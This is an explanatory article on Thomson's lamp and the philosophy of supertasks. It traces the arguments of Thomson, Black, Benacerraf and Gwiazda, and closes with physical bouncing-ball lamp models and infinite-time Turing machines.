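# Thomson's lamp: can infinitely many tasks be completed?

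## What is Thomson's lamp, and what did Thomson think it proved?

Thomson's lamp is a thought experiment in which someone switches a lamp on and off infinitely many times within two minutes. The puzzle is whether the lamp is on or off when the two minutes are up. James F. Thomson (1921–1984), a British philosopher, published it in *Tasks and Super-Tasks* (1954). He wanted to show that nobody could complete an infinite sequence of tasks in a finite time. Philosophers now call such a sequence a supertask, a word Thomson coined. His puzzle descends from the paradoxes of Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, who argued that motion is impossible because a runner would have to complete infinitely many journeys to get anywhere.

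### The lamp and the argument

The lamp has a single button in its base. If the lamp is off, a press turns it on, and if it is on, a press turns it off. It starts off. The first press takes one minute, the second half a minute, the third a quarter of a minute, and each later press takes half as long as the one before it. The first n presses together take

1 + ½ + ¼ + ... + 1/2^(n−1) = 2 − 1/2^(n−1) minutes.

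The first press ends at 1 minute, the second at 1½, the third at 1¾, and the tenth about an eighth of a second before the two minutes are up. Every press ends before the two-minute mark, so none remains to be made at that point. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the lamp's states after successive presses are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so it is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number. The puzzle concerns the lamp's final state, meaning its state at the first instant after every press is done. Thomson's question was about logic, so it doesn't matter that no finger could move this fast. Later writers have designed physical versions of the lamp.

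His argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that the lamp starts off and that someone has pressed the button infinitely many times on this timetable.
2. At two minutes the lamp is either on or off.
3. It is not on, because the presser never turned it on without at once turning it off.
4. It is not off, because the first press turned it on, and after that the presser never turned it off without at once turning it on.
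5. So the lamp is neither on nor off, which contradicts step 2.
6. So nobody can have pressed the button infinitely many times.

### Limits and orderings

The figure of two minutes is the sum of an infinite series. A partial sum is the total of the first n terms. For 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... the partial sums are 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on, and their limit is 2. Salmon, in *Space, Time, and Motion*, gives the standard definition that a number L is the limit of a sequence if, for any margin greater than zero, every term after some point lies within that margin of L. If the margin is 1/100, the eighth partial sum is within it, since it falls short of 2 by 1/128, and all the later ones are closer still. The sum of an infinite series is defined as the limit of its partial sums, so nobody has to perform infinitely many additions to find it.

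The total time the presses take approaches a definite value, but the sequence of lamp states, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., has no limit. It keeps returning to both 0 and 1, and no number lies within ¼ of both.

Thomson also relied on a distinction between two ways of ordering infinitely many things. The ordering 1, 2, 3, ... has a first member and no last, and mathematicians call its order type ω (omega). If one further member comes after all the others, the order type is ω+1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* gives the example 2, 3, 4, ..., 1, which has a last member but no next-to-last one, since infinitely many numbers come between any earlier number and the final 1. The presses of the lamp's button have type ω. The times at which they end, with the two-minute mark added, are 1, 1½, 1¾, ..., 2, which have type ω+1.

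### The dispute over Zeno's runner

Zeno's arguments about motion survive only in other people's reports. In one of them, as Aristotle reports it, whatever moves must reach the half-way stage before it reaches the goal. Thomson restated this argument with two premises. The first is that to complete any journey you must complete infinitely many journeys, to the midpoint, then to the midpoint of what remains, and so on. The second is that nobody can complete infinitely many journeys. It follows that nobody ever completes a journey. Since people plainly do, most philosophers rejected one of the premises. Thomson summed up the reply of those who rejected the first as "You couldn't, but you don't need to", and the reply of those who rejected the second as "You must, but you can".

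In 1951 the philosopher Max Black argued that infinitely many tasks cannot be completed. He was responding to the usual mathematical answer to Zeno, that infinitely many distances can have a finite sum. If Achilles chases a tortoise that has a 100-yard start, and runs ten times as fast, he must cover 100 yards, then 10, then 1, then 1/10, and so on, for a total of 111 1/9 yards. Black accepted the arithmetic. But he objected, in a passage Szabó quotes in *Tasks and Ultra-tasks*, that the sum gives the time and place of the meeting only if there is a meeting, and leaves open whether Achilles can get there by performing infinitely many tasks. Black didn't think it helped that the tasks get easier. In a passage reproduced in the course notes *Zeno and Black* (2006), he compared them to square circles, since a tiny one is just as hard to draw as a huge one. Norton's *Supertasks* quotes his central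 claim, that the expression "infinite series of acts" is self-contradictory, where an act is something with a definite beginning and end.

Black argued for this with three imaginary machines, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, that move marbles between two trays. Alpha starts with infinitely many marbles on its left. It moves the first to the right in one minute and rests for a minute, moves the second in half a minute and rests for half a minute, and so on, stopping after four minutes. Beta and Gamma share a single marble. Beta moves it from left to right in one minute, Gamma moves it back in the next, and they repeat this in half a minute each, then a quarter, and so on, also stopping after four minutes. Beta is meant to leave the marble on the right and Gamma to leave it on the left, so they cannot both succeed. But they do the same kind of work on nearly the same timetable, so if either could succeed,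 the other could too. Black concluded that neither can, and that Alpha must also fail because it makes exactly the same movements as Beta.

The step from Beta to Alpha is the doubtful one, because Gamma keeps undoing Beta's work and nothing undoes Alpha's. Szabó tries to justify the step with a hybrid machine. Each time it carries a marble to the right, another drops into the left tray from a tray above. Like Alpha, it moves infinitely many marbles, and like Beta, it always picks up from a tray that holds just one. Yet each of the hybrid's marbles moves to the right once and stays there, whereas Beta's marble never settles. Szabó also claims much less than Black, who alleged a self-contradiction. Szabó grants that all the hybrid's marbles may lie on the right at the end, and denies only that the machine would have put them there.

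The single marble passing back and forth is another version of the lamp. Black's machines came first, as Norton points out, but the lamp has had more attention. Thomson called his argument virtually equivalent to one of Black's.

Richard Taylor, in *Mr. Black on Temporal Paradoxes* (1951), and J. Watling, in a later article, accused Black of assuming what he had to prove. They said he supposed that if someone has performed a number of tasks, one of those tasks came last, which amounts to supposing that the number is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) describes the same difficulty as an ambiguity in "complete", which can mean performing the final step of a series or performing every step. A finite series that is complete in one sense is also complete in the other, but a series of type ω has no final step, so it could only be completed in the second sense.

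Taylor and Watling also had a method for completing infinitely many tasks in a finite time, which they took from Bertrand Russell. In 1936 Russell was answering the philosopher Alice Ambrose, who held that it is logically impossible to run through the whole decimal expansion of π. In his reply, which Copeland reproduces in *Accelerating Turing Machines*, Russell said he would have called it "medically impossible". He argued that a man's skill might grow so fast that he performed each operation in half the time of the one before, and then the whole infinite series would take only twice as long as the first operation. The presses of the lamp's button follow the same schedule.

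### Doing each and having done them all

Thomson thought that the defenders of supertasks had confused the claim that each of infinitely many tasks is possible with the claim that someone could have performed all of them. The second claim does not follow from the first, just as the fact that each runner in a race could win it does not imply that they could all win it together.

Thomson's own illustration was a lump of chocolate. Suppose you can cut any lump in two, and both pieces are always lumps of chocolate. One of these assumptions must fail for real chocolate once the pieces are single molecules, but the assumptions are consistent with each other. Under them, you can cut the lump into any finite number of parts. There are infinitely many such numbers, but infinity is not one of them. So although the lump is infinitely divisible, it does not follow that anyone could have divided it into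 infinitely many parts.

Thomson found the same mistake in Russell's recipe. For any number n, we can imagine a machine that writes down the first n numerals in 2 − 1/2^(n−1) minutes. This gives us infinitely many possible machines that each do a finite job, but it doesn't give us a single machine that writes down all the numerals in two minutes. The man with the growing skill would have to improve infinitely many times, which is itself a supertask, so imagining him can't help anyone who doesn't already find supertasks conceivable.

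All this shows only that a certain inference fails. Thomson acknowledged that its conclusion might still be true, so he needed the lamp to argue that it is false. He added a second case in which one machine writes every digit of π within two minutes while another displays 0 or 1 depending on whether the latest digit is even or odd. The puzzle is what the second machine displays at the end. Copeland considers this version weak because two machines that cannot work as a pair may each be possible alone.

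### No last press, and no half-lit lamp

Thomson denied that Taylor and Watling's charge against Black also applies to the lamp, though it seems to. He agreed that there is no last press, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the last press turned the lamp on. But he was asking about the net result of the whole sequence of presses, which he thought was a fair question. He also observed that infinitely many tasks can include a last one. For example, on Russell's timetable someone could name every positive integer except 32 in two minutes, and then name 32. The namings would have order type ω+1.

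To get at the net result he turned the lamp into arithmetic. Switching it on adds 1 to its value and switching it off subtracts 1, so the final state ought to be the sum of the series

+1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ...

The partial sums of the series are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which have no limit, so on the usual definition the series has no sum. Other definitions do give it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that takes the first partial sum, then the average of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. The results are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, ..., which approach ½, the Cesàro mean of the sequence. Thomson knew that mathematicians assign the series the value ½, but he rejected it as an answer because we attach no sense to a lamp's being half-on. The value does reflect the fact that half the presses in the long run leave the lamp on, but this is a fact about the time before the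 two minutes are up. Thomson inferred that we have no settled way of working out what someone has done when he has done a supertask.

Thomson also objected to supertasks associated with a convergent series. Watling had argued that making every addition in 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... would get you to 2. Thomson imagined a machine that makes these additions on Russell's timetable and prints each result on a tape. It prints 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on, all less than 2, so it makes every addition without ever computing 2. The sum is 2 because mathematicians define the sum as the limit, and Watling could not use that definition to prove that the adding itself would lead there. Thomson concluded that the impossibility of a supertask has nothing to do with whether some associated series converges. This fits a little awkwardly with the lamp, where the contradiction seems so sharp precisely because the states have no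 limit. His more general objection is that a sequence of tasks with no last member has no result of its own, and the adding machine illustrates this with a series that does converge.

### Why the runner is safe

If supertasks are impossible, Thomson had to explain how anyone can cross a room. He considered a course from 0 to 1 and the set of points 0, ½, ¾, ⅞, ..., which he called Z. Z has no last point and does not include the finish, 1. Now suppose that a runner had occupied every point in Z and no point beyond them all. He could not be at a point in Z or between two of them, because he would still have others ahead of him, and by assumption he is not beyond them all. He would therefore be nowhere on the course. Thomson held that this absurdity is exactly like that of having pressed the button infinitely many times.

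A real runner avoids it by arriving at 1. Arriving is not an extra stretch to run after the others, since no gap separates the stretches, taken together, from the finish. The stretches form a sequence of type ω, but completing a journey means arriving somewhere, and the points at which the runner arrives, 0, ½, ¾, ..., 1, form a sequence of type ω+1. He gets through all the stretches by doing one thing. Thomson remarked that the order to run infinitely many journeys turns out, on any intelligible reading, to be the order to run, and that a supertask of this kind "is just a task".

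On Thomson's account, Zeno's argument therefore fails because "completing infinitely many journeys" has two meanings. Benacerraf (1962) explains both in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*. If the phrase redescribes a single continuous run, then completing infinitely many journeys is possible, and everyone who travels does it. If it means infinitely many separate acts with pauses between them, then Thomson thinks it impossible, but no traveller has to do it. Neither meaning makes both of Zeno's premises true. Thomson could thus agree with Black that supertasks are impossible and still accept that people move.

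This solution does not depend on order types alone. Naming every integer except 32, and then 32, is also a sequence of type ω+1, but Thomson did not want to allow it, because we can ask what a parity machine would display at two minutes, just before the speaker names 32, and we have no answer. We cannot ask the matching question about the runner, because there is no point immediately before his destination. An infinite sequence of tasks is therefore possible only if it has a last member and no stage at which this kind of unanswerable question arises.

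Thomson was less consistent about what is wrong with supertasks. The lamp argument ends in a contradiction, which would make them logically impossible. But when ½ fails as an answer, he concludes only that nobody has explained the concept, and a few pages later he supposes that talk of supertasks is "senseless". Benacerraf, who denied that the lamp leads to a contradiction at all, noticed that Thomson moves between these verdicts without choosing. They are hard to reconcile, because a contradictory description must have a meaning for us to tell that nothing fits it. If talk of infinitely many completed presses has no meaning, then step 1 of the lamp argument contains no real supposition, and no contradiction can follow from it.

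## Does the argument show that no one could complete infinitely many tasks?

The usual answer is no, and it comes from Paul Benacerraf's 1962 reply to Thomson. Benacerraf agreed that the lamp must be either on or off at the two-minute mark, but denied that Thomson had ruled out either state.

### Two lamps, two endings

Benacerraf described two people, each with a lamp. Aladdin presses his lamp's button on Thomson's timetable, and his lamp is on at the two-minute mark. Bernard does the same, and his lamp is off at that mark. If Thomson's argument worked, both descriptions would be self-contradictory.

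Thomson says that Aladdin's lamp cannot be on at the two-minute mark because Aladdin never turned it on without at once turning it off. But Aladdin did all his switching before the mark. It follows only that after any time at which the lamp was on, there was a later time, also before the mark, at which it was off. This leaves the lamp's state at the mark open. The argument that Bernard's lamp cannot be off fails in the same way. Thomson's instructions fix the lamp's state at every instant before the two-minute mark, but not at the mark itself. Shagrir, in *Super-Tasks, Accelerating Turing Machines and Uncomputability*, compares them to a description of a function that covers every time from 0 up to, but not including, 2. The function can have any value at 2 without conflicting with the description.

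Benacerraf also gave an example in which nobody presses anything. Suppose that every number below 1 is either "fair" or "foul", and that someone calls ½ foul, ¼ fair, ⅛ foul, 1/16 fair, and so on. The limit of the sequence is 0, which must also be fair or foul. By Thomson's reasoning it can't be foul, because a fair number follows every foul one, and it can't be fair, because a foul number follows every fair one. Yet nobody would conclude that the sequence is impossible. Whoever made up the labels hasn't yet said which one 0 gets, and could choose either.

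Benacerraf rewrote Thomson's argument to keep the part he thought was correct. Thomson's two reasons show that the instructions entail neither "on" nor "off" at two minutes. To get a contradiction, Thomson would have to add that the instructions must entail one or the other, which is plainly false. He instead added that the lamp must be on or off, which is true but irrelevant. Similarly, a tossed coin must land heads or tails. The statement that someone tossed it entails neither result, but this doesn't make tossing coins impossible.

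### The digits of π and the value ½

Benacerraf named Thomson's two π machines Albert, which writes the digits, and Bosco, which displays 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one. Bosco has a rule for what to display when Albert produces a digit, but at two minutes Albert is no longer producing any. If Bosco were instructed to go on to the digits of √2, supplied by a third machine called Cuthbert, it would display 1 as soon as it started on them, because the first digit of √2 is 1. But that 1 would come from the extra instruction, not from the digits of π.

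Bosco's rule amounts to a function f, where f(n) is 1 if the nth digit of π is odd and 0 if it is even. Since π begins 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the first five values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Thomson was in effect asking for f(ω), the value at the position after all the finite ones. π has no digit there, so f has no value there. Benacerraf concluded that the argument "proves too much", because if the missing value showed that Bosco could not exist, it would also show that f could not exist, and f is a well-defined function.

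The argument about ½ needed a separate answer because it seemed to give the lamp a definite value that no lamp can have. The sum of the first n terms of +1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... gives the lamp's value after n presses. Thomson assumed that the sum of the whole series gives its value after all the presses, but Benacerraf saw no reason to believe this.

He extended the fair and foul numbers to show why. Suppose a fraction k/2^n, with k odd and smaller than 2^n, is foul if n is odd and fair if n is even. The partial sums of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... are then ½ (foul), ¾ (fair), ⅞ (foul), and so on. Their limit is 1, which is neither fair nor foul because the labels apply only to numbers below 1. The series still exists, because the sum of a series need not have a label just because every partial sum has one. This series converges in the ordinary way, so the mismatch doesn't depend on the unusual method that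 gives Thomson's series the value ½.

Benacerraf thought that in both the lamp and the π case, Thomson's question about the outcome did not fit what he had described. Thomson had described a supertask, whose tasks have order type ω. His question would have had an answer if he had described a sequence of type ω+1, with one more task after all the others, which Benacerraf called a "super-duper-task". The moments involved do have type ω+1, because there must be a first moment after all the presses, but nobody has to press the button at that moment. The presser could light a cigarette instead. Thomson had denied assuming a last press, and Benacerraf did not accuse him of assuming one. He objected that Thomson expected the presses to determine an outcome that only something further could determine.

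### Must the runner reach the finish?

Benacerraf traced this expectation to Thomson's comparison of the lamp with the runner, who was supposed to reach 1 by covering every point in Z (0, ½, ¾, ⅞, ...). Benacerraf replied that even the runner could, logically, cover every point in Z without reaching 1. He imagined a genie ordered to occupy every point in Z and then vanish.

A defender of Thomson would object that the genie must vanish somewhere, so there must be a last point he occupied. If that point came before 1, he missed some of the points in Z, and if it was 1, he reached the finish. Benacerraf answered that there need not be a last point. When a point divides a line in two, it can belong to the part on its left or the part on its right. If 1 belongs with the points the genie covered, it is the last point he occupied. If it belongs with the rest, it is the first point he did not occupy,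 and no point is the last he occupied. The same choice arises for times, since there may be a first moment without him and no last moment with him.

To show that someone could describe such a case, he had the genie shrink while running, so that the genie's height is always in proportion to the distance left. The genie is half his full height at ½ and an eighth of it at ⅞. If he vanishes at 1, as ordered, he has occupied every point before 1 but not 1 itself. The shrinking alone does not guarantee this, because he could reappear at 1 at full size without contradicting anything that happened before. If he had any height at 1, he would have occupied it.

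So the runner has to reach the finish only if he goes on existing. We normally assume that he does, but Benacerraf held that this is not a truth of logic. Even with this assumption, the comparison with the lamp fails. A runner who moves continuously and goes on existing must be at 1 when the time is up, because 1 is already on the course. A lamp that goes on existing must be on or off at two minutes, but its existence doesn't determine which.

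### Why adding a premise is not enough

Thomson's argument is invalid without the premise that the lamp's state at two minutes follows logically from its states before then. With that premise, he can derive the contradiction. Benacerraf discussed this repair in a dialogue with an imaginary opponent.

Benacerraf first answered that the contradiction would show only that the supertask can't be completed if the premise is true, and the premise might be false. He then considered an opponent who supposes that the premise is true, and replied with the example of a cat that has no hat on. "The hat is on the cat" contradicts the true statement "The hat isn't on the cat", but this doesn't make it impossible for a cat to wear a hat.

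If the premise were obviously true, the argument would show at most that the supertask is obviously impossible. Benacerraf was happy to grant that it is, since Aladdin, Bernard and the lamp's parts would soon wear out. But Thomson had claimed that supertasks are logically impossible. The opponent next proposed that the premise is a necessary truth. Benacerraf answered that this would be enough only if the necessity were logical, so that denying the premise would be a contradiction. The premise would have to be analytic, meaning true because of what its words mean.

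Even an analytic premise would not complete the proof unless Thomson could show that it was analytic. Otherwise there would be a much shorter proof:

1. Someone has performed a supertask.
2. Nobody has performed a supertask.
3. This is a contradiction.

Line 2 is the proof's only extra premise, and it is analytic if supertasks are self-contradictory. But the proof would convince nobody, because the only reason to think line 2 is analytic is the conclusion it is supposed to support.

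This standard is demanding, but it follows from what Thomson set out to prove. Someone who only wanted to show that nobody could press a real button infinitely often could appeal to facts about fingers and switches. Benacerraf acknowledged that it is hard to show that a statement is true by meaning alone, and that the concepts involved might be too confused for anyone to do it. He thought that would be a problem for Thomson, because calling a description self-contradictory is already a claim about what its words mean.

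### What Benacerraf did not claim

Benacerraf thought it was still an open question whether supertasks are possible. In his view, Thomson had successfully refuted the arguments that they are possible, and he had only refuted Thomson's arguments that they are not. Someone could still prove them impossible by showing, for example, that the meaning of "task" includes some minimum length of time, because infinitely many tasks would then take forever. Another way to settle the question would be to show that a correct account of the words "infinite", "completed" and "task" lets us combine them without contradiction, which would prove supertasks possible. Benacerraf suspected that nothing about completing a series of tasks requires the series to be finite.

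Benacerraf also suspected that we cannot describe any circumstances in which we would be justified in saying that someone had completed a supertask. We can only detect intervals down to a certain length, but we can divide up the tasks as finely as we like. An observer would see the lamp flicker faster and faster but could never establish that it had flickered infinitely often. The story of Aladdin doesn't solve this problem, because we simply stipulate that he made all the presses. Benacerraf contrasted a supertask with a man eight feet tall, whom we can easily imagine even if we have never met one.

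Benacerraf thought this explained why Thomson wavered between calling supertasks impossible and calling talk of them senseless. In his view, neither conclusion follows from a failure of imagination. Before hearing about the shrinking genie, a reader might be unable to think of anything that covers every point in Z without reaching 1. On hearing the story, the reader recognises that the genie does this, and could not recognise this if the description were contradictory or meaningless.

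### Thomson's concession

Thomson replied in "Comments on Professor Benacerraf's Paper", published in Wesley Salmon's anthology *Zeno's Paradoxes* in 1970. He wrote that Benacerraf's article showed beyond doubt that much of his own paper was mistaken. According to *Hypercomputation, Frege, Deleuze* (2015), which quotes the reply, he accepted the force of the criticism of both the lamp argument and the comparison with the runner. He said he had thought of the runner example "as a kind of joke", since a runner who has occupied all the points in Z is simply at 1.

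But he still thought there was "some conceptual difficulty" about a lamp that someone has turned on and off infinitely often, because we can ask what state it is in immediately afterwards. He thought this difficulty did not depend on how he had tried to derive a contradiction. In reply to the point about the super-duper-task, he agreed that the presser should not perform a further act at the two-minute mark, because it "would only get in the way". Without one, though, there is still "a last uncaused transition", as the lamp passes from its endless switching into whatever state it is in at two minutes, and he wanted to ask about this transition. He thought the same kind of question arises for supertasks in general, because the times of the tasks approach some bound and we can always ask what the world is like at that bound.

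Shagrir writes that Thomson came to admit that his argument was worthless. That is a fair verdict on the proof, but Thomson did not withdraw the question behind it. Aladdin's lamp can be on at two minutes without contradiction, yet no press turned it on and left it on. Shagrir thinks Benacerraf's reply leaves people uneasy because they still expect the final state to depend on what happened earlier. He thinks they expect this because they confuse two ways of looking at a machine that alternately prints 1 and 0. As a program, it goes through a series of steps, each depending on the one before, and all the steps are over before two minutes. As a physical object, it may still exist at two minutes, in a state that depends on its physical history. We cannot work out that state from the program, and the story leaves out the physical details that might determine it.

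*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) calls this missing connection the "Benacerraf gap". The paper is about imaginary machines that would use supertasks to compute what no ordinary computer can. Such a machine would have to give its answer after infinitely many steps, with no last step that could produce it.

### Does completing tasks require a last step?

Another argument against supertasks doesn't depend on the lamp's final state. In *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, Gwiazda (2012) imagined tennis balls numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Someone burns ball 1 at time ½, ball 2 at ¾, ball 3 at ⅞, and so on. The standard view is that no balls remain at time 1, since each has burned by then. Gwiazda argued as follows.

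1. To complete infinitely many tasks, you must get the number of tasks remaining down to 0.
2. If you do tasks one at a time, you can get to 0 only from 1.
3. If you attempt infinitely many tasks one at a time, there is no point at which 1 remains.
4. So there is no point at which 0 remain.
5. So you cannot complete infinitely many tasks.

The argument doesn't depend on how fast the tasks are done, so if it works, it also rules out completing them in an infinite time. Adding a last task after all the others wouldn't help, because nobody would ever get to it. For example, Thomson's speaker who saves the number 32 for the end would never say it.

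The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Gwiazda with Black as someone who thinks completing the tasks requires a final step. It replies to both that "complete" can mean either performing the final step or performing every step. Gwiazda denies that he assumes a last step, and step 1 of his argument does use the second sense, in which completing the tasks means leaving none undone.

But step 2 has the same ambiguity. If "get to 0" describes what a single burning does, step 2 is true, because burning one ball cannot empty a pile of two or more. It then follows only that no single burning brings the number to 0. To reach step 4, Gwiazda needs the stronger claim that there can be 0 balls at some time only if there was exactly 1 at an earlier time. That is true of finite piles, but the dispute is about whether it is true of infinite ones. He supports step 2 with a diagram in which arrows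 lead from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and from infinity only to infinity. Each arrow stands for one burning, so the diagram supports only the weaker claim.

Gwiazda says that anyone who rejects step 2 begs the question by assuming that supertasks are possible, but someone can doubt a premise without assuming that the conclusion is false. Gwiazda claims to have proved a logical impossibility, so by Benacerraf's standard he has to show that the stronger claim is true by meaning alone. He notes that Groarke relied on a similar principle in 1982, that a sequence of acts completes a task only if one of those acts completes it. This principle turns the first sense of "complete" into a rule, which a defender of supertasks has no reason to accept.

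The stronger claim would also imply that the runner cannot finish, if it applied to his stretches. Until he reaches 1, infinitely many stretches remain, and when he reaches it none do, so there is never exactly one left. If the claim held for everything people do in order, nobody could cross a room. Gwiazda could reply, as Thomson did, that the stretches are not separate tasks, but he would then need to explain why the counting works differently for tasks.

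Gwiazda's second argument is about hardworking Hans and lazy Lori, who each have a pile of balls to burn. Whenever Hans burns one, Lori checks whether his remaining balls still have the same order type as hers. They always do, since taking one ball from the front of an ω-sequence leaves an ω-sequence, so she never burns any. On the standard view, Hans has no balls at time 1 and Lori has infinitely many, even though their piles matched at every check. Gwiazda asks how Hans can have finished if burning a ball never brought him closer to finishing.

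The story relies on the same inference that Benacerraf objected to in the lamp argument. The piles match at every check, but every check takes place before time 1, so nothing follows about whether they match at time 1. Hans does make progress in one sense, because each ball he burns is gone for good. Lori's test doesn't detect this because it compares only the order types of the piles, not which balls are in them.

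Gwiazda's later paper, *Two concepts of completing an infinite number of tasks*, limits his proof to sequences of type ω and proposes a different kind of infinite sequence, which he thinks is possible. This sequence uses number systems that the mathematician Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, which contain infinite integers, each larger than every ordinary integer. If N is one of these, someone could press the lamp's button N times in an hour, with each press taking 1/N of an hour, an infinitely small time. There is a last press, and since every infinite integer is even or odd, the lamp ends in its starting state if N is even and in the opposite state if N is odd. This doesn't answer Thomson's question, because his presses form an ω-sequence, which is only the beginning of Gwiazda's longer one. Gwiazda finds it mysterious that the presses determine the lamp's final state in the longer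 sequence but not in the ω-sequence at its start.

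## What state could the lamp be in at the end?

The presses are consistent with the lamp being either on or off at the end, so to work out its final state we need to add a premise about how lamps behave. Some of the obvious premises are too weak to determine the state at two minutes, and a stronger one requires something that no lamp on this timetable could do.

### Three rules for lamps

The weakest candidate is the persistence rule, that a lamp keeps its state through any period in which nobody presses its button. Suppose the lamp switches at the moment a press ends. Then, under this rule, the lamp's state at time t is the same as at an earlier time t′ if no press ends after t′ and up to t. So the lamp is on at 1¼ minutes, because the first press ends at 1 minute and the second doesn't end until 1½.

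The rule can't determine the lamp's state at two minutes, because applying it would require an earlier time after which no press ended, and there is no such time. Press n ends 1/2^(n−1) minutes before the two-minute mark, so a hundredth of a minute before the mark, only seven presses have ended and infinitely many are still to come. Infinitely many also remain at any other time before the mark, however close. After the mark the rule applies again, so a lamp that is on at two minutes will still be on at three if nobody touches it.

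Norton discusses a similar rule, which he calls "continuity dynamics". Under this rule, the lamp's state at any time is the one that the last switching before that time put it in. There is no last switching before two minutes, so this rule doesn't give a state either. Thomson would have his contradiction if a lamp could never be in a state unless a last earlier switching had put it there, but that is false even of his own lamp, which is off at the start before anyone has switched it.

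Leon (2008), in *Criticism of Benacerraf's criticism of modern eleatics*, accepts Benacerraf's criticism but considers it incomplete. He argues that the laws of the lamp's functioning lead to a contradiction, and that this casts doubt on the consistency of the ω-ordering itself. Such an argument needs a law that applies at the two-minute mark. A law that the lamp changes only when someone presses the button is not enough. If the lamp is on at two minutes, it has not changed from off to on at that instant, because it was not off throughout any interval just before then. A stronger law might produce a contradiction, but this would show only that the law and the timetable cannot both hold. It would not be a reason to doubt the ordering 1, 2, 3, ..., which does not depend on how lamps work.

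Under a third rule, the state at any time is the limit of the earlier states. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has no limit, so neither final state would satisfy this rule, and a lamp that always satisfied it could not be switched on Thomson's timetable. But the rule is a strange one for something that jumps between two states, because even the first press breaks it if the lamp counts as on at the instant that press ends. The lamp's state is then 1, although its earlier states were all 0.

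The limit rule is much more plausible for the positions of moving bodies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on supertasks, Jon Pérez Laraudogoitia applies the rule to a version of Black's machines that carries a ball back and forth between two points. The ball's position approaches no limit, so it cannot be anywhere at the end and must have ceased to exist. This conflicts with what he calls the postulate of permanence, that no body suddenly goes out of existence without a trace. He concludes that the machine is physically impossible if both principles hold. A lamp switch that moves the same distance at every press has the same problem, and it would also have to travel infinitely far in two minutes.

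### A bouncing ball for a switch

Shrinking the switch's movements avoids this problem. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum described a switch that always moves at one unit of distance per unit of time. It drops 0.2 units onto a contact, rises 0.01 and returns, rises 0.001 and returns, and so on. This takes 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.002 + ... = 2/9 of a unit of time, and the switch's position approaches the contact.

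In 1996 John Earman and Norton used a bouncing metal ball instead. Norton supposes that the ball leaves the plate after each bounce with a fixed fraction k of its landing speed. The height it reaches is proportional to the square of its takeoff speed, so each bounce is k² times as high as the one before. Its time in the air is proportional to the square root of the height, so each flight lasts k times as long as the one before. If k is ½, each bounce is a quarter as high as the one before and takes half as long. If the first flight lasts a minute, the flights then last 1, ½, ¼, ... minutes, which add up to 2.

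At two minutes the ball is at rest on the plate, because its position must be the limit of its earlier positions. Coming to rest is not another bounce, just as the runner's arrival is not another stretch of the run.

Now connect the ball and plate to a lamp in either of two ways:

- In the first circuit, contact between ball and plate completes the circuit. The lamp is on when the ball touches the plate and off when the ball is in the air. It ends on.
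- In the second, contact short-circuits the lamp, so that the current bypasses it. The lamp is off when the ball touches the plate and on when the ball is in the air. It ends off.

Both lamps switch on and off infinitely many times in two minutes. Some people have thought their opposite results bring back Thomson's contradiction. Pérez Laraudogoitia replies that the lamps are different physical systems, and that each has only one final state. The difference between them confirms Benacerraf's point that the switching alone doesn't determine how the lamp ends up.

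Norton presents the circuits as a relative consistency proof. Proving directly that a description contains no hidden contradiction is often hard, so mathematicians instead reconstruct it inside a theory they already trust. In the nineteenth century they did this for geometries that break Euclid's rules. In one of these, a triangle's angles can add up to three right angles. Triangles drawn on an ordinary sphere behave this way, so if Euclid's geometry is consistent, this one is too. Norton's trusted theory is textbook mechanics with ideal circuits. If that theory is consistent, one lamp can switch infinitely often and end on, and another can do the same and end off. Benacerraf stipulated how Aladdin's and Bernard's lamps ended, but in Norton's circuits the mechanism produces the two endings.

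The proof makes the idealised assumptions that the ball keeps the same k through bounces far smaller than an atom and that the lamp responds at once. The contacts must also take no time, because the flights alone fill the two minutes. The first lamp is therefore dark until the end except at isolated instants, whereas Thomson's lamp stays on for half a minute after the first press.

This last difference is easy to remove. Norton describes a "staccato" runner who stops at each half-way point to plant a flag, taking ½ a minute over the first flag, ¼ over the second, and so on, so that the stops add only a minute in total. A switch could pause in the same way, staying on its contact for ½ a minute, lifting and returning in ¼, staying down for ⅛, and so on, rising less each time. After the first minute, its lamp would follow Thomson's timetable and end on. If contact instead short-circuited the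 lamp, and the switch were up when it was previously down and vice versa, the lamp would follow the same timetable but end off.

### Choosing a value

A theorist can also give the lamp a final state by adopting a rule for limits. *Supertask Computation* (Hamkins 2002) does this for computers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite program to read and write 0s and 1s in the cells of a tape. Jeff Kidder and Hamkins extended it to run for infinitely many steps and then carry on. After those infinitely many steps, the machine enters a special "limit" state, its reading head returns to the first cell, and each cell takes the lim sup (limit superior) of its earlier values. This means that a cell that stops changing keeps its value, and a cell that never stops changing gets 1. If 1 stands for "on", Thomson's lamp would end up on under this rule.

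One of Hamkins's programs uses this rule to search for the smallest item in an infinite ordering. It stores the smallest item found so far. Whenever it finds a smaller one, it replaces the stored item and flashes a marker cell on and off. If the marker is 1 at the limit, the stored item changed infinitely often, so there is no smallest item. If the marker is 0, the stored item changed only finitely often and is the smallest.

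But the rule is only a convention. If we wrote 0 for on and 1 for off, the same rule would leave the lamp off. A rule that sets a flickering cell to 0 would be just as consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Pérez Laraudogoitia, Bridger and Alper (2002) and Dolev (2007) as continuing to look for a use for ½, the Cesàro mean of the lamp's states, despite Thomson's complaint that no state of the lamp corresponds to it. Treating ½ as the lamp's average brightness is also a problem because the Cesàro mean gives every state equal weight, though each lasts half as long as the one before. The lamp is on for ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + ... = ⅔ of a minute, which is a third of the two minutes, so its average brightness over time is ⅓.

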